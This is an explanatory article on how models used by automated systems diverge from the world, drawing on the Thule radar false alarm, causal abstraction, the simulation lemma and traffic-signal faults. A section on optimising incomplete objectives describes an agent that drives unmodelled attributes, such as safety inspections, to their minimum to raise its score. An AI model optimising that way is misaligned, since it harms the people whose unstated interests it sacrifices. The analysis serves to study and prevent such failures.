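# The gap between a model and the consequences of acting on it, in robots and automated decision systems

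## Why do actions have effects that the model behind them leaves out?

A model is a simplified description of part of the world. Computers that control traffic signals, drug pumps, robots or benefit payments decide what to do using models of how vehicles cross a junction, how a body absorbs a drug, how a gripper meets an object or what a claimant earns. Every such model leaves out most of the world, but the action takes place in the whole world, so an unmodelled factor (something the model omits) can change how the action turns out. The model-to-world gap consists of the differences between a model and the world that affect the results of acting on the model. Roboticists, who often train and test their machines in simulators, call it the reality gap or the sim-to-real gap.

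Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that computers cannot escape this gap and that no proof about a program can close it. He was writing for a congress of physicians against nuclear war. The US Defense Department had by then spent millions of dollars on program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that programs are correct, and planners expected the proposed "Star Wars" missile defence to need at least ten million lines of code. Smith concluded that people could not sleep more easily even if engineers proved all such programs correct.

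### The moon at Thule

Smith opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth. According to Smith, who relies on newspaper reports, the people assessing the threat discounted it because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

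A declassified Air Force history supports his account of the main facts. According to Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, each of Thule's four search radars projected two flat fans of energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross both, and computers would calculate its path and where it would land. The moon crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado went to level five, the highest at the time. Ray writes that the staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed, and his explanation does not mention Khrushchev.

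Other accounts differ on details. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, date the alarm to 6 September, which is hard to reconcile with Ray's statement that the station began initial operations on 1 October. They add that an Air Force captain at the site switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and correctly inferred that they came from the moon. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, points out that some versions describe the staff calmly checking the equipment and others describe panic. Ray reports no panic, but might well have played it down in an official history.

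The search radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, and a pulse travels that distance and back in about 0.03 seconds. A pulse that reached the moon returned after 2.6 seconds and, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, looked on the screens exactly as an echo from a much nearer missile might have. Equipment built on the assumption that every echo returns promptly will match a late echo to a more recent pulse and so place the object far too close. Stone and Banner describe the lasting fix, which was to change the radar's frequency about every two seconds. That interval was shorter than the moon's echo time, so the echo always returned on a frequency the radar had already left.

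The Air Force's requirement of November 1957, which Ray quotes, called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it did not mention the moon. McManus (1996), who worked as a technician at Thule, gives a slightly different account of the failure in *BMEWS*. In that account, the angles and speeds of the moon's echoes did not fit the programmed description of a missile, but the number of echoes overwhelmed the computers. If so, the description of a missile was sound, and the designers were wrong about how many echoes could arrive at once. Either way, they had not planned for echoes from an object as large as the moon, a quarter of a million miles away.

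### Computer, model and world

Smith draws the model between the computer, with its program, and the world. The program's instructions and data are about objects in the model, such as "target", "vehicle" and "dose". They are about the world only to the extent that the model fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* cites Smith for the view that models mediate between programs and the world.

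According to Smith, computers differ from toasters and televisions, whose designers also use models, because a computer's makers write the model's description of the facts into the machine, which runs by manipulating that description. In his example, a traffic-light controller depends on assumptions about how much metal a vehicle contains and how fast it crosses. A bicycle may therefore fail to trigger the detector under the road, and a tractor may still be halfway across when the cross-traffic gets a green light. A drug-dosing system needs a model of the patient and the drug, which might represent the rate of absorption only as a number proportional to body weight.

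Logicians have a good theory of how descriptions and programs correspond to a model, a branch of mathematical logic called model theory, but Smith held that nobody had a theory of how the model corresponds to the world. One reason he gave is that logicians developed most of their formal techniques for mathematics and physics, and in mathematics the question hardly arises because the subject matter is itself made up of abstract structures. The other is that there was little agreement on what such a theory would look like or whether anyone could make it formal.

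### What a proof of correctness compares

To prove a program correct, a programmer needs a specification, which states precisely, in the model's terms, what the system should do but not how. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification requires one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program lists the turns and stops. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Because both are written in terms of the same model, the proof doesn't show whether that model fits the world. Smith thought calling this "correctness" was somewhere between misleading and immoral, and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

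A proof can therefore succeed while the system does the wrong thing, and this can happen in two quite different ways. Smith illustrates one with a program that factors numbers. Its specification is to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to rule out the trivial answer. A second version adds that neither A nor B may equal 1. The program may now return −1 and −14, or 4 and 3.5, because the specification still allows negative numbers and fractions. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 would fix the case of 14, but then 13 would have no answer.

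The model in this example is ordinary arithmetic, which is sound. The fault is that the programmer wrote down something different from what they wanted. At Thule, the fault was in the model, which left out the moon. The designers wanted a warning of missiles. Even if they had specified this correctly in terms of objects crossing radar fans, and the program had met the specification, it could still have mistaken the rising moon for missiles. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed the problem. He doesn't separate the two kinds of fault this cleanly, since he also blames the 1-and-14 error on unclear thinking about the model, but they need different remedies. Someone who knows what they want can repair a bad specification at a desk, whereas finding a fault in a model takes some contact with the thing modelled.

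Models and specifications also differ in what has to change when there is a mismatch. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner as saying that a buyer whose computer fails to meet its specification expects a working computer and would not accept a revised specification. A scientific theory that doesn't match the world must itself be changed, and a model is like a theory in this respect. Smith observes that practice is messier, because specifications are long formal texts with bugs of their own, and programmers who try to prove that a program meets one usually end up changing both. He considers this a real benefit of attempting proofs, since the attempt forces people to write down their assumptions.

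Engineers call the two kinds of check verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, given the model, and a proof of correctness does only this. Validation checks against observations that the model is good enough for its intended use. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2024), the current American military instruction on simulations, defines the terms in nearly the same way. Verification compares a model with its developer's description and specifications, and validation compares it with the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The intended use matters because no model is accurate for every purpose. Software engineers also use validation to cover the factoring error. In the textbook by Pezze and Young, it includes checking a product against people's actual requirements, which necessarily involves human judgement.

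Smith argues that even a careful author cannot put everything into a specification, because it always rests on background assumptions that nobody has listed. His example is a buyer who specifies a refrigerator by an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit, a price and a volume. A cool plastic bag might meet this specification, and so might a machine that hurls projectiles when the door opens. The specification is also too strict, because a perfectly good refrigerator will fail it if the owner unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside. To exclude those cases, the author must describe proper use, including the relevant part of the kitchen. People reading a contract fill in such things from common sense, which Smith says the programs of his day lacked.

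### Partial models, whole actions

Smith argues that a model with nothing missing would be useless, because someone who tried to take account of everything would never reach a decision. A model describes its subject at some level of abstraction, which means that it includes some things, properties and distinctions and ignores others. A dosing model includes the patient's weight but not the patient's taste in music. A hospital blueprint shows how the beams connect but leaves out the proteins in the wood and whether surgeons will find the operating theatre any good. Dropping detail and grouping unlike cases together gives the modeller regularities simple enough to reason with.

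Anything left out of a model may turn out to matter when someone acts on it. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines abstraction to include discarding aspects of a real system and lumping several of them together. It notes that any abstraction carries the assumption that it does not significantly affect the intended use.

An action affects the real world, including parts the modeller left out, and nobody can choose which parts it will affect. A nurse's model of a patient might include only weight and absorption rate, but an injected drug enters a body that may also have allergies and contain other medicines. Smith's own example is a ploughman, who digs up the real field rather than his model of it.

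Acting can also show how good the model was. Smith describes an industrial robot that builds a three-dimensional representation of a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt, reaches for it, and uses cameras or force sensors to check whether the wheel was where the representation showed it. To learn this way, a system needs sensors that detect the error and a way to revise the model, and it must be able to survive the mistake. A missile-launch system fails the last condition. Smith gives little weight to testing such a system in simulation instead, because a simulation is itself built from a model. If the modeller left out the moon, the simulation will have no moon either, and the program will pass the test despite the omission.

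The argument applies to people as much as to machines, since human reasoning also works from partial models. Smith says that people should be uneasy about a plan for a computer to decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe, and, for much the same reasons, about giving a person the same few seconds. He suggested slowing the weapons down. Philosophers and computer scientists went on to dispute at length how much a proof about a program can establish.

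### Five ways a gap arises

Smith's examples of how a model and the world can differ, together with the later problems that Ray records with the warning radars, fall into five kinds, though Smith does not classify them himself.

- The model omits a factor. The designers of the Thule station made no provision for echoes from the moon.
- A quantity in the model is wrong. The traffic controller in Smith's example allowed for crossing speed, but the figure was too high for a tractor.
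- The model puts different things in one category. Electrical interference from vehicles near the Thule antennas registered as objects crossing a radar fan, until the Air Force fitted the vehicles with suppressors.
- An action has an effect through a channel that the model lacks. Technicians used signal generators to maintain the radar receivers, and stray signals from the generators produced false reports of threats; after that, staff ran the generators only inside screened rooms.
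- The world changes after someone makes the model. The first satellite had been in orbit for about a month when the Air Force wrote its requirement in 1957, and by 1961 satellites and their fragments were setting off alarms at Thule and at the sister station in Alaska.

The same fault can be of more than one kind. If the traffic model had a single class called "vehicle", its error about the tractor can be described as either a wrong number or a bad category. The description affects how an engineer repairs the fault. An engineer who sees a wrong number will measure more crossings and adjust the timing for everyone, while one who sees a bad category will look for a detector that can tell a tractor from a car.

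## When does something left out of the model change the outcome?

Most of what a model leaves out makes no difference to the outcome. Leaving out a detail means treating different situations as the same, which does no harm if the action has the same result in all of them. A dosing model can therefore ignore a patient's taste in music. But a traffic model cannot safely treat a tractor as a car, because the same action can have different results for each.

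Computer scientists have made this condition precise using causal models, which describe how changing one quantity changes others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from experience to maximize reward, have worked out how small errors build up over many actions. They have also shown why searching hard for the best action tends to make an omission more harmful.

### Lowering cholesterol by 20

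Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), imagine researchers who notice that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease, and who recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know there are two kinds of cholesterol. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) causes heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) prevents it. A diet can lower total cholesterol, the sum of the two, by lowering either one, so experiments with different diets will give different results.

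Suppose a risk score is 0.02 × LDL − 0.03 × HDL. A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a score of 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. A doctor can lower the total by 20 by reducing LDL to 110, which lowers the score by 0.4, or by reducing HDL to 30, which raises it by 0.6. If LDL falls by x and HDL by 20 − x, the score changes by 0.6 − 0.05x, so the patient benefits only if LDL accounts for more than 12 of the 20 points. Lowering total cholesterol by 20 therefore doesn't determine how the score changes, however accurately the doctor measures the total.

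*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that total cholesterol includes very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL) as well as LDL and HDL. If a modeller sets the total to a new value and leaves all three components unchanged, the equations contradict each other. The modeller has to specify which component changes. If it is LDL, then LDL must equal the new total minus HDL minus VLDL, and the action has a unique result.

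Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities in their version. HDL and LDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of them is high. A person with high LDL and low HDL has a 0.8 chance of heart disease, while a person with low LDL and high HDL has a 0.1 chance. The average risk in their imaginary population is 0.48, so an instruction to bring someone's total to medium could help or harm. People whose total is already medium have an average risk of 0.61, because most of them have the harmful combination, but a person moved to medium would have a risk of either 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which combination they ended up with.

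A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If everyone in the trial took a drug that produced the good combination, the measured risk would be 0.1, even though another drug with the same effect on the total could produce a risk of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider that single figure misleading and suggest reporting the whole range, weighting the possibilities by how likely they are, or answering "can't tell".

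Whether an action is ambiguous depends on the outcome someone cares about. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and a medium total gives a risk of 0.3 whatever the patient's HDL level. HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Setting the total therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but an ambiguous effect on the other disease, even though the model and the action are the same.

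According to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some dietary experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. They attribute the conflict to treating total cholesterol as a cause in its own right. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) reworks the example and argues that a model in which heart disease causes high cholesterol also gives wrong predictions about interventions, even though the two are correlated.

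### The condition for a sound abstraction

A model that uses total cholesterol is a coarser version of one that uses LDL and HDL. Rubenstein and colleagues state when a coarse model still predicts the effects of actions correctly. Their condition needs two translations. One, written τ (tau), turns a detailed state into a coarse one; here it adds LDL to HDL and keeps the risk score. The other, written ω (omega), turns a detailed action into a coarse one, so that "lower LDL by 20" and "lower HDL by 20" both become "lower the total by 20". Write D(i) for the detailed model's probabilities of each outcome after action i, and C(j) for the coarse model's probabilities after coarse action j. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

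τ(D(i)) = C(ω(i)) for every detailed action i under consideration.

Carrying out the action in full detail and then simplifying the result (left) must give the same answer as simplifying the action and then predicting the result with the coarse model (right). The formal definition also requires every coarse action to correspond to at least one detailed action. If one detailed action can build on another, their coarse versions must be able to do so as well.

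Every detailed way of carrying out a coarse action must therefore have the same coarse result. If actions i and k translate into the same coarse action, then C(ω(i)) = C(ω(k)), so τ(D(i)) must equal τ(D(k)). Total cholesterol fails this test because the two ways of lowering it by 20 leave the patient with scores of 0.7 and 1.7, and no coarse model can predict both. Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn in *Abstracting Causal Models* that a modeller should not merge variables into a sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. If the score is a weighted sum of those variables, they can be merged only if all their weights are equal. For example, if LDL and HDL both had a weight of 0.02, any way of lowering total cholesterol by 20 would lower the score by 0.4.

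Soundness also depends on which actions the modeller considers. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, so a model that records only the number of votes from each group is sound for every choice of advertisements. But if a canvasser persuades one particular voter, the coarse model has no matching action, because it doesn't represent individual voters.

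Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a modeller can drop a variable in two cases without changing the model's predictions about the remaining variables. In the first, the variable affects nothing else in the model. In the second, the model has no feedback loops, none of the actions under consideration sets the variable directly, and the modeller treats its influence as random variation. Both results are easy to misapply.

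Nobody could act on the moon, so the designers of the Thule radar station could have left it out of their model and kept the model sound, provided that the model's random variation included echoes like the moon's. Instead, they left out both the moon and its effect on the radar.

A more serious limitation is that the test for soundness can miss side effects. Suppose a drug lowers LDL and also damages the liver, and nothing else in the model depends on the liver. A model without the liver still predicts every remaining variable exactly, so it passes the test but gives no warning of the harm. The mathematics guarantees only that the coarse model is right about the variables it keeps, so someone still has to decide which variables are worth keeping.

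Beckers and Halpern found that the condition of Rubenstein and colleagues is too permissive. Because it compares probabilities, it places no limit on what the coarse model predicts in circumstances that have no chance of occurring. They constructed two unrelated models that each count as an abstraction of the other, by allowing no actions and giving each model only one possible set of circumstances. Their stricter definition requires that acting in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then acting in the coarse model, in every set of background circumstances, however rare. It also derives the translation of actions from the translation of states, so that a modeller cannot pick a convenient one. The stricter definition is more useful for safety because operators often use a system in places where the rare circumstances are common.

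Few models meet such a condition exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure the shortfall by α, the largest distance between the answers from the two routes over all the allowed actions and circumstances. A sound abstraction has an α of 0. Suppose the doctor can lower either LDL or HDL by 20, but not some of each. A coarse model that predicts a fall of 0.4 in the risk score is right if the doctor lowers LDL but wrong by 1.0 if the doctor lowers HDL, so its α is 1.0. Predicting a rise of 0.1 gives the smallest possible α, 0.5, because the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in both cases.

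The worst case is sometimes unrealistic. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't worry that the heater will reach that average by roasting one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues use this example to explain why they also define an average error, which weights the error of each detailed action by the action's probability. If nine in ten treatments act on LDL, the model that predicts a 0.4 fall in risk has an average error of only 0.1. For a patient who gets the tenth treatment, the error is still 1.0, and the risk rises instead of falling as predicted.

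### Small errors over many steps

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action starts from the state the last one left. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, to work out how much damage a slightly wrong model can do over time. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out the lemma's standard proof and then improves on it.

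The lemma compares the world with a model that has the same states and the same actions. At each step the system receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state with certain probabilities. It follows the same policy, or rule for choosing actions, in both. The lemma uses these quantities:

- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as a reward now.
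- V(s) is the value of state s, meaning the discounted total reward that the policy can expect in the world from s onwards. V̂(s) is the same quantity in the model. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
- ε_R is a limit on the difference between the world's and the model's expected reward in any state.
- ε_T is a limit on the difference between their probabilities for the next state. To get this difference, one adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states, which mathematicians call the L1 distance.

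The lemma states that, for every state s,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the model's rewards are exactly right and the L1 distance ε_T is 0.01, which means the model puts half a percentage point of probability on the wrong next states. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, so a model that places 99.5% of the probability correctly at each step could still be wrong by about half of the largest possible value.

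The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. Apart from errors in the reward, the model can go wrong by averaging over the wrong next states, or by giving those states the wrong values. The wrong averaging costs at most ε_T/(2(1 − γ)), because it moves ε_T/2 of probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). The wrong values cost at most D, where D is the largest value error in any state. Together these give

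D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left side and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. In the worked case, each step adds at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495 of new error, so the total error is at most 0.495 / 0.01 = 49.5.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the part of the bound due to wrong transitions grows with the square of this horizon, so errors about rewards are mild by comparison. A wrong transition can happen at any step, and it can lose all the reward that would have followed.

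Lobel and Parr show that the original bound overstates the damage when the horizon is long. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T at every step, and over 200 steps of 0.01 this adds up to an L1 distance of 2, which means that the world and the model have nothing in common. In fact each step preserves at least 99.5% of whatever overlap remained, so after 200 steps the two still share at least 37% of their probability. Tracking the overlap gives a smaller bound:

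|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

With correct rewards and an ε_T of 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Original bound | Bound from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

In the last row, the original bound is useless because it is larger than any possible value. The improved bound is still alarming, and nobody can lower it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches it exactly. The two states could represent a working machine, which earns 1 per step, and the same machine permanently broken, which earns nothing. The machine never breaks in the model, but in the world it breaks with probability 0.005 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model's value is 100 and the true value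 is 66.9. An engineer who tested the machine for 100 steps would have a 61% chance of seeing no breakdown.

None of this covers an omitted factor, because the lemma assumes that the world and the model have the same states, define rewards over them, and differ only in the numbers. Suppose the machine breaks only in hot weather, with probability 0.05 per step, and a tenth of the engineer's records come from hot weather. A model with no temperature variable will learn a breakdown probability of 0.005, which matches the average in the records and gives a value of 66.9. During a long heatwave, the machine's true value is only 16.8. The engineer could add temperature to the states and apply the lemma again, but only if someone suspects that temperature matters.

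Even with the right variables, ε_T is hard to obtain because it must hold in every state, and data cover only the states that some earlier policy visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error over the data instead. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) raises the more basic objection that several standard assumptions in the theory depend on where the analyst draws the line between the agent and its environment. It argues that data from ordinary operation cannot verify such assumptions.

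### Why optimising makes omissions worse

The simulation lemma applies to a fixed policy. An optimiser chooses whichever of many policies scores best in the model, which favours policies the model overrates. Suppose a planner has ten plans, each truly worth 50, and the model rates each one 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. The error for any one plan averages zero, but the chance that at least one of the ten is overrated is 1,023 in 1,024, so the planner will almost always choose a plan rated at 60 and get 50. It will also almost always pass over an eleventh plan that is truly worth 55 but underrated by the model.

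Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly optimal policy by at most twice the error for a fixed policy, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the optimiser chose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε_T of 0.01, the loss is at most 66.2 out of 100.

Omissions from the objective cause harm more systematically. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a principal, the person whose interests matter, and an agent, the machine that acts for this person. The state of their world has L attributes, such as speed, affordability and safety, and the principal always prefers more of each. The agent's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Under these assumptions, if the agent's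 optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by lowering a missing attribute further and spending the freed resources on one that its objective includes.

Suppose a scheduling program divides a maintenance crew's 100 hours a week between repairs and safety inspections, and its score is the number of repair hours. The crew's employer cares about both, with a utility of ln(repair hours) + ln(inspection hours), where ln is the natural logarithm. The program starts with 20 hours of repairs and keeps adding repair hours to raise its score.

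| Repair hours | Inspection hours | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The employer gains at first because the crew had been doing too few repairs, so an employer who checked only the early weeks would conclude that the objective was good. Utility falls after the halfway point, and it falls without limit as inspection hours approach zero, although the program's score improves by only 1% between the last two rows.

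Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimising any incomplete objective drives utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, pushing any attribute to an extreme must be either infeasible or disastrous. More precisely, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary. If the agent stayed inside such a set, some state there would score highest on its objective. But the agent could always score higher by taking a little more from an attribute the objective leaves out, so it eventually leaves the set. This is true for every level of utility, so the decline never stops at any level.

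The conclusion fails if neglect does only limited harm. Suppose the employer's utility is the square root of repair hours plus the square root of inspection hours. Utility is highest, at 14.1, when the time is split equally, and it cannot fall below 10 even if a program abandons inspections completely. If repairs count double and the crew starts with a single hour of them, utility rises from 11.9 to 20 when the program moves every hour to repairs. The best split would give 22.4, but the employer is much better off with the incomplete objective than with no program at all.

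The argument also fails if the attributes do not compete. With separate crews for repairs and inspections, the program gains nothing by cutting inspections. The argument also concerns an agent that keeps optimising, so a program that stopped at 50 hours of repairs would only have helped the employer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that propose limiting optimisation for this reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal can do better by using an objective that refers to the full state of the world, or by revising the objective over time. An employer who noticed the missing inspections in time could add them to the score.

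The theorem is about a gap in the specification, whereas the heatwave example is about a gap in the model. A gap in the model forces a gap in the objective, because an objective written in terms of the model cannot include inspections if the model leaves them out. It also makes the problem harder to correct, since a program with no data on inspections cannot report that they have stopped. The program can sacrifice inspections without representing them, simply by trying different schedules and keeping those that produce more repairs.

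### Learned models that come with an error estimate

Many recent systems learn a "world model" from data, so no person chooses what the model leaves out. The model compresses camera images or other sensor readings into a small internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such models lead to unsafe decisions. Errors can accumulate over a long imagined sequence of actions, and optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

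A model can leave out information that safety requires because the task doesn't require it. Some world models learn only what helps them score well. MuZero, for example, plans its moves by predicting rewards, values and promising actions, without reconstructing what it observes. Such a model may treat two histories as the same because they lead to the same reward, even though they differ in a way that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in acting leaves too little time to stop.

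*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviews recent work that trains the model and estimates its abstraction error together. This work builds on bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two systems behave by comparing their rewards and transition probabilities. Unlike the simulation lemma, these metrics can compare systems with entirely different sets of states, so they apply when one system is a compressed version of the other. As in the test for a sound abstraction, the model predicts the next compressed state, the system acts, and the engineer compares the prediction with the compressed version of what actually happened.

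A suitable error estimate can catch some omissions. If a machine has a thermometer but its learned model ignores the reading, the predictions will be too optimistic on hot days and too pessimistic on cool ones, and the estimate will detect these errors. If the machine has no thermometer, or its data contain no hot days, the estimate can be close to zero even though the model will fail in a heatwave.

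According to Delgrange, current estimates are conservative and often static. They assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution, or that the system has already explored every state. Learning breaks these assumptions because an improving policy often reaches new states. Delgrange describes a robot that learns to deliver packages along a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut with a high predicted reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has hardly any data on that route and none on the forklifts there.

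Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate while the robot works. A verifier, a program that checks the model against a formal specification, would mark the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data. The robot could also plan fewer steps ahead wherever the estimated error is high. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange does not report a test of the complete system. One existing method it would extend, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. The method needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to large problems. It also offers little protection against an omitted factor if every model in the set has the same variables, because forklifts missing from one model will be missing from all of them.

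## What do traffic signals leave out?

In Smith's example, a traffic controller misses a bicycle and gives a tractor too little time. These are real faults that engineers know well and have only partly repaired. Newer controllers that learn their timing in a simulator usually keep these faults and can acquire others, because the simulator also leaves things out.

### Detecting a bicycle

Many traffic signals detect vehicles with an induction loop. Road workers cut a slot in the surface, often a square about two metres across, lay a few turns of wire in it and seal it. A unit in the roadside cabinet sends an alternating current through the wire, which produces a changing magnetic field above the road. When a car stops over the loop, the field drives small circulating currents, called eddy currents, through the car's metal underside. These currents produce an opposing field that lowers the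 loop's inductance, a measure of how strongly it resists changes in current. If the inductance falls by more than a set amount, the unit registers a vehicle.

Smith described the problem in terms of iron content, which is slightly wrong. Iron by itself raises a loop's inductance, but the detector responds to a fall. At the frequencies detectors use, eddy currents lower the inductance by more than the iron raises it, even in a steel car. Detection depends on how much conducting metal is over the loop, how close it is to the road and which way it faces. An aluminium bicycle can therefore trigger a detector that a steel one does not.

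A bicycle has little metal, and most of it is upright. In the middle of a rectangular loop, the field runs vertically, so it passes alongside the wheels and induces hardly any current in them. Directly above the wire, the field runs sideways and passes through the wheels. This makes a cyclist who stops over the wire much easier to detect than one who waits in the middle of the lane. Where a side street gets a green light only when the loop detects someone, an undetected cyclist has to wait for a car to arrive or ride through the red.

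Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but it may then register cars in the next lane. They can also lay the wire in a different pattern, with extra runs down the middle or diagonally across the lane, so that a bicycle is more likely to cross one. Some cities install cameras, radar or a push button. Others leave the detector unchanged and paint a symbol on the road to show cyclists where to stop so that it registers them. Since 2008, California law has required newly installed and replacement detectors to detect bicycles and motorcycles.

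### Clearing the junction

After the yellow light, most signals show red in every direction for a moment, so that a vehicle that entered late can get out before the cross traffic starts. Engineers set this all-red time with a simple formula:

all-red time = (junction width + vehicle length) ÷ assumed speed.

The calculation includes the vehicle's length because its rear has to clear the junction too. A 6 m car travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) takes (20 + 6) ÷ 13 = 2 seconds to clear a junction 20 m wide.

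A tractor and trailer 12 m long, moving at 4 m/s, needs (20 + 12) ÷ 4 = 8 seconds to clear a 20 m intersection. If it enters just as the yellow ends, its front has gone only 8 m when the cross traffic gets a green light, and the last 4 m of the trailer are still behind the stop line. It will be in the way for another six seconds. Cyclists can have the same problem, since a 2 m bicycle moving at 5 m/s needs 4.4 seconds.

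Current American engineering guidance uses the same formula, with a standard vehicle length of 20 feet (6.1 m) and, for traffic going straight on, usually a speed at or above the posted limit. Some agencies subtract a second because waiting drivers take time to react to a green light, which would halve the time in the example. Under the national manual on signs and signals, the all-red time should not normally exceed 6 seconds, so allowing enough time for the tractor at an ordinary junction would go beyond the guidance.

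Engineers don't make the all-red time long enough for the slowest vehicles because that would delay everyone else. Suppose a signal has a 90-second cycle in which the right of way changes twice. Raising the all-red time from 2 to 8 seconds adds 12 seconds per cycle, or 8 minutes per hour, when nobody may enter, for a vehicle that may come once a day. Drivers who get used to a long all-red may also start to take advantage of it. Engineers therefore rely on other people to notice the slowest vehicles, and American traffic law generally requires a driver with a green light to give way to anyone still in the junction. Some signals also have detectors that hold the red while a late vehicle crosses. The hardware that makes a signal flash red when two conflicting greens light up doesn't help here, because the signal is working as its designers intended.

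### Lamps that no longer melted snow

Many cities have replaced the incandescent lamps in their traffic signals with light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which need roughly a tenth of the power and last for years. The old lamps turned most of their electricity into heat, which melted the snow that stuck to the lens. This benefit was unintended, and a comparison of running costs would count the heat only as waste. LED lenses stay cold, so wind-driven snow can cover them completely.

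Press reports in December 2009 blamed snow-covered LED signals for dozens of crashes across the United States and at least one death. In Illinois that April, a driver went through an obscured signal and killed a woman who was turning left on a green light. The crash count comes from what local officials told reporters. Without a comparison with similar storms under the old lamps, we can't tell from that count how many crashes the old lamps' heat would have prevented.

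Cities kept the LEDs and sent out crews with brooms and compressed air to clear the snow. They also tried water-repellent coatings, reshaped visors that keep snow off the lens, and heating elements that switch on in the cold, and they reminded drivers to treat an unreadable signal as a stop sign. The new lamps met their specification for brightness, colour and power, so testing those would not have revealed the fault.

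### Signals that learn in a simulator

In the usual design for learned signal control, a program receives the number of vehicles in each lane, chooses which movements get a green light, and earns a reward for short queues or delays. It learns by trying many timings, including terrible ones, so researchers train it on simulated traffic. A policy that works well in the simulator may fail on a street where vehicles behave differently.

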